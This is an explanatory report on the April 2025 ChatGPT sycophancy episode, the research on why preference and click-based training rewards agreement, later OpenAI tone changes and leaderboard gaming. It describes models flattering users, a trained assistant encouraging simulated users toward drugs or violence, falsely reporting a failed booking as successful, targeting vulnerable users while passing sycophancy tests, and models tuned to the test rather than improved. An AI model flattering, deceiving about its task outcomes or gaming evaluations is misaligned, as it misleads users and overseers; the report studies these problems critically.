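GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The company chose the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the people who ran ChatGPT considered daily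 and weekly return an important measure.

OpenAI says that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company had reason to want because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Part of the explanation is that the reward is a weighted sum of signals, so adding a new one dilutes the others unless engineers rebalance the weights. Memory and fresher data may have affected the model in other ways.

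Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a later paper by researchers at Meta, tested 14 models on messages containing claims that often deserved a challenge, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the writer. A profile that matched the writer raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The people and their profiles were synthetic, and real memories are patchier, so the 7-point average doesn't estimate the effect of memory in ChatGPT.

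Before release, every candidate also goes through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. Accounts of what staff reported differ. OpenAI's post says some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" because some were more concerned about its tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The reporters describe it as too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts staff noticed something off, and both could be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally but never raised it as a formal objection.

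The company's other checks did not reveal the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Its safety evaluations focused on harm that malicious users might do with the model, whereas flattery harms well-meaning users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

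OpenAI therefore had to choose between good figures and the unease of a few experts. It chose the figures, and later called this the wrong decision. The rest took just over a week:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began to release the update.
- **Friday 25 April.** The release was complete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality.
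- **Saturday and Sunday.** Users complained that ChatGPT was showering them with praise. Somebody asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and learned that it had potential. OpenAI watched the early usage data, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April.** Staff met in an improvised war room, and OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
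- **Friday 2 May.** OpenAI published its longer explanation, having posted a shorter one earlier in the week.

Users in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked within a day. The people who complain on social media are a small and unusual group, and they may have disliked it from the start. Flattery may also be easy to miss until other people point it out. Someone who hears that her idea is brilliant may believe it, but she will doubt it once strangers post that the model gave much worse ideas the same compliment. An A/B test can't detect this because each participant sees only her own conversations.

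### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to a version from late March, known inside the company as GG. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was among them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before. The rollback removed the most conspicuous flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a default model that had already worried Altman.

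GG also complicates the explanation, because if the thumbs signal was new in the April update, it can't have caused the flattery in the March one. OpenAI's two posts don't make clear how new it was. The longer one calls the clicks an additional reward signal that the update introduced. The shorter one says, as if describing normal practice, that OpenAI teaches its models using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Willison (2025), in the blog note *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

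OpenAI may have used the clicks earlier in some other form, or GG's flattery may have come from other sources, such as paid raters or the example answers that models learn to imitate. Either way, the April update strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had. According to the Times, the teams in the war room concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI was less definite in its public statement, which gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed.

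### Whether raters reward agreement

Researchers had warned about this risk well before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now superseded. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

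The team then looked for the cause in the comparisons mentioned earlier, which came from a public collection of choices by Anthropic's paid raters. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

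They also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A preference model learns to imitate raters' choices, and developers use it to score answers during training. The Claude 2 preference model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. A company can therefore reduce the reward for flattery by making its corrections more helpful. In the weighted example, raising the correction's approval score from 0.60 to 0.75 would move the tipping point from about 44% to about 67%.

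The raters in that experiment did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so corrections did not threaten their pride. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging answers about their own beliefs and plans, so they may well rate corrections more harshly than paid raters do.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 preference model, while using the preference model to choose the highest-scoring of several answers reduced others. The model being trained was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contribute.

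The Meta researchers' study of human votes, described earlier, included 18,060 comparisons from the same collection. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of them and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points where the user had made a correct factual claim, but only 3.4 where the user had taken a mistaken position on a moral or personal matter. In such cases, raters in a different collection, which covered five countries and was created to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

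A company could use these findings to choose its raters and examples more carefully, but that wouldn't remove the risk. If raters mostly reward agreement when the user is right, the preference model may still learn to reward agreement when the user is wrong.

### Training on users' clicks

Unlike paid raters, users who click to rate an answer are judging a reply to their own message. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what might happen if a developer trained a model on these clicks alone. They couldn't ethically do this with real users, so they had other language models play the users and rate the answers. In each round, the assistant held conversations, received ratings, and learned to give more answers like those rated positively. Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small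 Meta model that had already received safety training and almost always behaved well before the experiments.

Within a few rounds of training, the model behaved badly. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged simulated users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. In political conversations, it agreed with extreme opinions. When a flight-booking tool failed, it told the customer that the booking had succeeded, which earned a better rating because the customer couldn't see the error.

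The researchers then had only some of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, including those of Sharma and colleagues, often showed little or no change after training. In the 2% case, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

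OpenAI relied on an A/B test, which reports averages, and an average can hide harm to a small group. In another invented example, 98% of users give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers under both the old and the new version. The remaining 2% are vulnerable, and their thumbs-up rate rises from 50% to 90% because the new version encourages their worst ideas. The overall rate rises from 79.4% to 80.2%, so the company would see the harm as a slight improvement.

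Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, and sometimes made the model look better on tests without making it behave better. Using another model to discard harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about the failed booking and instead talked customers out of travelling, which the filter didn't catch.

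These results are evidence of what can happen, but little evidence of how much of it happened in ChatGPT. The researchers chose situations where they expected bad incentives and wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful answers. Except in the tests with added safety data, their assistant had no main training signal to restrain it, whereas OpenAI used clicks as one signal among several. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to single out vulnerable users.

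### Which real conversations users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), published in January 2026, analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who had co-led the 2023 study, worked on it with colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning ones that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions for them. Another Claude model classified each conversation without the researchers reading it.

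For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up more often in conversations with moderate or severe potential than in the average rated conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects. In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common problem was sycophantic validation, such as treating everyday coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance. Users often asked for confirmation, received it, and then built a more elaborate theory on it.

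The ratings also depended on whether users noticed any harm. Conversations in which a user visibly adopted a false belief got more thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users acted on the assistant's advice against their own values got far fewer, often because the users came back to say they regretted it. A typical complaint was about a message to a partner that the assistant wrote and the user sent. Ratings can therefore alert a company to mistakes that users discover in the same conversation, but they reward mistakes that users never discover.

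This is the closest public evidence to the data used to train GPT-4o, but it has limits. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from the rest. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been approving of something else in it. There is no data on how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Disempowerment potential is also broader than sycophancy, since someone who asks for a complete break-up message and gets a good one may be pleased with the help rather than any flattery. Severe cases were also rare in ordinary use. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

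The same paper tested whether a preference model shares users' taste for disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such answers, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Selecting the responses it ranked highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A company can evidently build a training signal without the bias of raw clicks, though this one didn't correct the problem.

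### What OpenAI changed and what it left unexplained

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and adjust its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It would also add sycophancy tests to its release process and invite volunteers to try some versions early. It committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results were good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have stopped the update. But OpenAI still makes the decision, and it has to be willing to give up a version that users return to more often.

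OpenAI didn't say in either post how much weight the clicks had, what the primary signal measured, or whether the clicks remained in training afterwards. It also didn't report how large the A/B test was or how much HH increased daily return, so outsiders can't judge how tempting it was to release HH. OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, which would have required training versions that each left out one change and comparing their sycophancy.

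Removing clicks would not fully solve the problem, because automated judges can reward agreement too. The Meta researchers picked 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected to cause trouble, and had Claude write marking instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. A small model trained to satisfy such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. The gap was modest but grew throughout training. Values picked at random had no consistent effect.

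OpenAI's promise on long-term satisfaction is also hard to assess because the company didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction. Return visits are the obvious candidate, since they take longer to collect than clicks and include people who never click. But HH had done well on daily return, so a company using this measure alone would have released HH again. Asking users weeks later whether they had followed the advice and were glad they did would better reflect their interests, but it would be slow, and people who still believed a false idea would say they were satisfied.

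## How usage goals and rivals' gains shaped later ChatGPT releases

OpenAI began tracking return visits about two years before the April 2025 update, when its rivals were still rushing to respond to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to record how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial. Until then, OpenAI had cared about whether its research demonstrations impressed people, and colleagues asked him why it mattered if anybody used the product.

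### What a return visit measures

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post from 4 August 2025, OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that a shorter visit is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. The post also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

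A company can sincerely avoid trying to hold people's attention and still gain from flattery that brings them back. Someone who opens ChatGPT for five minutes every morning to hear that her shop will succeed adds almost nothing to time spent, but she is a daily user. A break reminder might shorten her session without reducing OpenAI's count of daily users.

A high return rate is also weak evidence that ChatGPT's users are benefiting. In late 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the result doesn't show that it harmed them.

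### GPT-5 and the demand for GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI claimed that it gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. The claim is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a cut of that size could mean a fall from 60% of answers to 20%, or from 15% to 5%.

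The change had some outside support. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users disliked GPT-5 and called it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later said that some of them had wanted more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

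GPT-5's release was a rare public test of what happens when a provider cuts back on validation, but other changes made at the same time make the result hard to interpret. GPT-5 also replaced several models and introduced a system that decided for users how much reasoning each question needed. Some of the anger may have been about losing a familiar tool or the ability to choose. People who complain also don't necessarily leave, and OpenAI didn't publish how many did.

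By mid-October, Altman was ready to give the critics more of what they wanted. He wrote on social media that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Its safety team had estimated from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

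OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's personality settings. By November the presets included Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky, and OpenAI was testing separate controls for warmth and emoji, according to IT Brief UK. Such settings could reduce the pressure to flatter everyone, since one manner no longer has to suit both people who want comfort and people who want criticism. They don't protect someone who picks comfort but needs criticism. OpenAI also still decides how the default behaves, which matters most for people who never change the settings.

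### Code Orange

In October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

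No other public report links a rival's gains so directly to dissatisfaction with a less validating assistant. But the remark about the safer version is the reporters' paraphrase, so Turley may have meant that people missed the praise or that they found the answers slow or dull.

Some invented numbers show how a company could reach such a goal. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, roughly its size at the time, and each of them opens it on three days a week on average:

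daily active users = 800 million × 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 343 million

A 5% increase is about 17 million more people on an average day. OpenAI could get there by attracting 40 million new weekly users who behave like the existing ones. It could also get there with no new users if existing ones went from 3 days a week to 3.15, which is one extra day roughly every seven weeks. A slightly warmer manner, faster answers or a better image generator might achieve that, and any resulting increase would count equally toward the goal.

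The Wall Street Journal also reported the October alarm, in an article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. According to the article, Google's Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store after Google released Nano Banana, an image generator. Gemini's surge that autumn therefore seems to have come more from image generation than from flattery. The Journal also reports that OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange in the spring to deal with sycophancy, a few months before it used the same alarm to speed up growth.

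OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) described it as warmer and more empathetic than its predecessor. OpenAI later said feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that user demand for warmth influenced a release. It is weaker evidence that rivals did, because OpenAI didn't mention them and much of the work on GPT-5.1 probably began before Turley's announcement.

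Warmth is also different from sycophancy. OpenAI tightened some of its rules in the same weeks. On 27 October, it added a section to the Model Spec on respecting users' real-world ties, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. We can't tell from the rule alone how well GPT-5.1 followed it.

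### Code red

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called it "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). He wanted to improve speed, reliability and personalization, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that OpenAI postponed other projects, including AI agents and advertising.

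The "code red" memo was less unusual than its name makes it sound. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before, when it wanted staff to drop lower priorities and focus on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

A week later the Journal reported that Altman had also asked for "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), the version printed in the Indian newspaper Mint, explains that these signals include one-click feedback from users. It says Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback and could now get the main benefit, a significant rise in daily active users.

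If that account is right, OpenAI's chief executive responded to a rival's success by asking for more of the kind of training that had contributed to the April 2025 sycophancy. However, "better use" of the signals could mean giving them more weight, or it could mean filtering out clicks that reward flattery. The claim that Altman wanted to give the signals more weight is the reporters' interpretation. Articles in other outlets, such as Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, don't independently confirm it because they draw on the Journal's reporting.

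A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback against expert review, safety systems and testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. Both statements are consistent with a memo asking for better use of user signals, but OpenAI did not specify in either one how much weight those signals had before or after the memo.

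The longer text that Low reposted also helps explain how GPT-4o could have become flattering before OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal, a question OpenAI's posts about the April update left open. People involved in training told the Journal that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them, and one person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users "a 'wow' bump". Staff raised concerns about relying too much on these signals, but OpenAI continued the practice.

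This suggests that people returned for something other than greater ability, perhaps the model's manner. It also means that the temptation was larger than OpenAI's account conveyed. But the person was anonymous, gave no figure and didn't say which alternative the increase was measured against. Users can also vote for clearer, better-organised answers that don't score higher on a science test.

OpenAI's first release after the memo was GPT-5.2, in December. According to the Journal, executives hoped it would appeal particularly to coding and business customers, and they overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it. Competition can also affect sycophancy by rushing releases, which leaves testers less time to notice problems, although the Journal doesn't report that these employees were worried about tone. Altman planned to end the code red after releasing another model in January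 with better images, more speed and a better personality.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025, which would make the number several times higher.

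The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's appeal, because only paying customers could still choose it. If one user in twelve paid, as in late 2026, then 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of those who had the option, which is still a small group. These users protested that GPT-5.2 lacked GPT-4o's understanding, and Fortune attributed part of the difference to guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model.

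OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model most associated with flattery, while Google was catching up. This is only weak evidence against the idea that competition always rewards the most flattering assistant, because OpenAI had other reasons to withdraw the model. Few people still used it, keeping it available cost money, and it had become a legal liability.

### Changes of tone in 2026

OpenAI's release notes record frequent adjustments to the fast "Instant" models that handle everyday conversation:

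| Date in 2026 | Model | Change to its manner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in conversation, with fewer overlong answers |

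Between the March and May updates, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default, which gave more personalised answers and used fewer emoji. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT, and that even subtle changes in tone can cause a backlash.

The changes didn't consistently increase or reduce flattery. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more conversational and then, less than three weeks later, more measured. In March, it cut back on teasers, which look like engagement-seeking because they invite another message whether or not the user needs one. OpenAI didn't explain where the teasers came from. Training could have produced them unintentionally if users or raters tended to reward answers that promised more.

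None of these entries gives a figure for sycophancy, so they don't show whether the more conversational versions agreed with users more often. In August, a later edition of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced that the Model Spec had clarified its rule on how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, but it again gave no measurement.

The most explicit change came on 29 October, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI said the update would make answers more concise and reduce excessively flattering language, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. The main model for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. The same day, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core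 values*. Tone should now adapt to each person's preferences, which leaves more room for praise when users prefer it.

OpenAI published several test results for the Luna update but no before-and-after comparison of flattery, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The new version made more factual errors than the one from earlier in October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its average answer to the health questions in HealthBench shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and its length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Its score on a mental health test fell by about three points, to 48.68. Shorter answers cost less to produce, which matters when users pay little or nothing, so saving money may explain part of the update, along with any wish to make ChatGPT more candid.

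Complaints about coldness continued. In late November, some users who received an early version of a merged Chat and Work mode said it had stripped ChatGPT of its personality, according to TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*. One user was looking for alternatives, but mainly because the merger would limit his use of the best models.

### Whether rivals caused the changes

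The record indicates that in late 2025 OpenAI's leaders worried about rivals, set a goal for daily use and took complaints about ChatGPT's coldness seriously. It doesn't show that ChatGPT became more sycophantic as a result, or that OpenAI would have behaved differently without competition from Google.

The timing is the best argument that competition shaped these releases. GPT-5 validated users less when it came out in August, Gemini gained users in the following weeks, and by mid-November OpenAI had released a warmer model. Turley and Altman both cited competitors when they raised alarms. In his memo, Altman linked making better use of user signals to rising on LM Arena, a preference leaderboard where Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI.

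But OpenAI's interest in bringing users back predates the pressure from rivals. It began measuring return visits in 2023, was training on users' choices by 2024, and released the flattering April 2025 update when ChatGPT was well ahead. OpenAI had therefore developed the habits that the claim attributes to competition before it had a serious rival. Rivalry may have made it act faster or accept more risk, which is a smaller effect than creating the incentive.

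OpenAI also faced pressure from investors, which can't be cleanly separated from competition. By late 2025 the company had signed commitments worth up to $1.4 trillion for data centres and chips, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe heavy pressure to justify its valuation by increasing how many people use and pay for ChatGPT. A monopolist with the same commitments would also need more users, but investors worry about growth partly because customers can go to Google.

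Public mockery led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering April 2025 update. Competition may have added to the pressure, because mockery is more dangerous to a company whose users can switch to a rival. Competition could therefore have pushed OpenAI both to cut flattery in the spring and to restore warmth in the autumn.

### Internal records that would separate the explanations

OpenAI's earlier usage targets could help show whether competition led to the 5% goal in the Code Orange memo. If the company had set a similar goal for daily users in early 2025, before Gemini's gains, then the memo only gave an ordinary goal more urgency. The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* shows that OpenAI did set long-range user targets. A goal that managers raised or brought forward in October because of Google would be better evidence of competitive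 pressure. Financial forecasts that promised investors the same 5% would suggest that money was the main reason.

Training records would show what Altman's request for better use of user signals meant in practice, including how much weight each signal had before and after 1 December. If engineers gave users' clicks more weight and cited Gemini 3 as the reason, the case that competition drove the change would be much stronger. If they kept the weight constant and removed clicks that rewarded flattery, the reporters' interpretation would be wrong.

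OpenAI's A/B tests could show whether a warmer ChatGPT wins users from rivals or only makes existing users return more often. Suppose the company had tested a warmer version both in countries where many people use Gemini and in countries where few do. If weekly retention rose by two percentage points in both groups, rivals would make little difference. If it rose by three points where Gemini was popular and one point elsewhere, some of the gain would probably come from people who would otherwise have switched. Surveys of people who left after GPT-5 would help check this, since some may have moved to Gemini for its image generator and others may have stopped using assistants altogether.

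The most direct evidence would be a list of the versions OpenAI chose not to release, with their sycophancy scores and retention figures. If the company kept its promise to block releases over a model's behaviour, the list would show how many daily users it gave up to avoid sycophancy, and whether it became less willing to do so after October.

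## Tuning models to win head-to-head votes

The preference leaderboard that Altman mentioned in his "code red" memo began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Anyone can type a prompt on its website and vote for the better of two answers, or declare a tie. The resulting ranking puts developers under pressure to outrank each other, which a monopolist would not face.

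### How votes become ratings

Arena rates models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for estimating skill from contests between pairs. Every AI model gets one number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, then:

A's expected share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal ratings give A a 50% share. With a 50-point lead, 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75, so A's share is 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 57%. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%.

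Arena calculates ratings from the votes by finding the set of ratings that makes those votes most likely. This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas a simple tally of wins would favour a model that happened to face weak ones. It can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If voters prefer A to B 64% of the time and B to C 64% of the time, the method puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of their contests.

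The prediction holds only if a single number can describe each model's strength and the votes are a fair sample of how people would judge that model. A developer that chooses which results to publish violates the second condition.

### What a high rank is worth

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that evaluations shape what clients and investors think of a model. They describe a 44-point lead on this leaderboard as grounds for serious bragging, and found people publicly discussing leads of 5 to 20 points. By the formula, a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of votes, and a 5-point lead 50.7%. A company can therefore claim to have the best model in the world when only slightly more than half of voters preferred its answers.

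The top position changes hands quickly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google retook it on the 21st with a different version of Gemini. Building a new model takes much longer than a week, so Singh, Nan and colleagues infer that the companies were testing several versions at once.

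Neither team measured how many customers a higher rank brings. Most people who use an assistant have probably never looked at a leaderboard, so the benefit is likely to come through press coverage, investors and business buyers. Leaderboard rank is therefore a weaker and less direct incentive than the daily usage figures OpenAI tracks, but a developer can act on it within weeks.

### Learning what voters like

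A developer can rise in the ranking without building a more capable model by learning how voters like answers to look and sound. In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the leaderboard, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called style control. It adds four features of each pair of answers to the rating calculation: length, headers, bold text and lists. Length enters as a relative difference:

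length difference = (A's length − B's length) ÷ (A's length + B's length)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count as nearly equal, at −0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ much more, at −0.33. The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, separately from the effect of which model wrote it.

Length mattered most by far, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If a typical difference in length counts as 1 on the normalised scale, the usual convention, the longer answer gains about 43 rating points. That would turn an even contest into a 56% win. Several models moved a long way once LMSYS removed these effects:

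| Model | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

These models are long obsolete, but the table shows how much a model's rank can depend on presentation. The correction may go too far, though. An answer that works through a maths problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right, so removing the effect of length can take away credit it deserved. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

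In April 2025 LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, did the same for tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, defined as enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral answers 64% of the time and mildly negative ones 78% of the time.

Most of that advantage seems to come from other features of cheerful answers. When the operators included length and formatting in the same calculation, the weight for a very positive tone was 0.029, about an eighth of the weight for length. Emoji made almost no difference. Grok-3 and a version of Meta's Llama 4 still fell in the corrected ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Tone therefore affects votes, but a developer trying to climb the ranking in 2025 would have gained much more from longer answers than from more cheerful ones.

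Developers can also learn voters' taste directly from the data. The leaderboard's operators share conversations with companies whose unreleased models they test, and Bansal and Maini report that developers have trained models such as Google's Gemma on chats from the leaderboard. To measure what such training might achieve, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. On ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the largest share, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on other kinds of task improved little, which suggests the model had learned the test more than it had improved in general.

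LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions, and that a language model, not human voters, grades the answers. Singh and colleagues had argued that its results closely match the real leaderboard's, with a correlation of 98.6%. Even so, the 112% figure comes from one experiment on a substitute for the leaderboard, and doesn't mean that a leading company could double its share of real votes.

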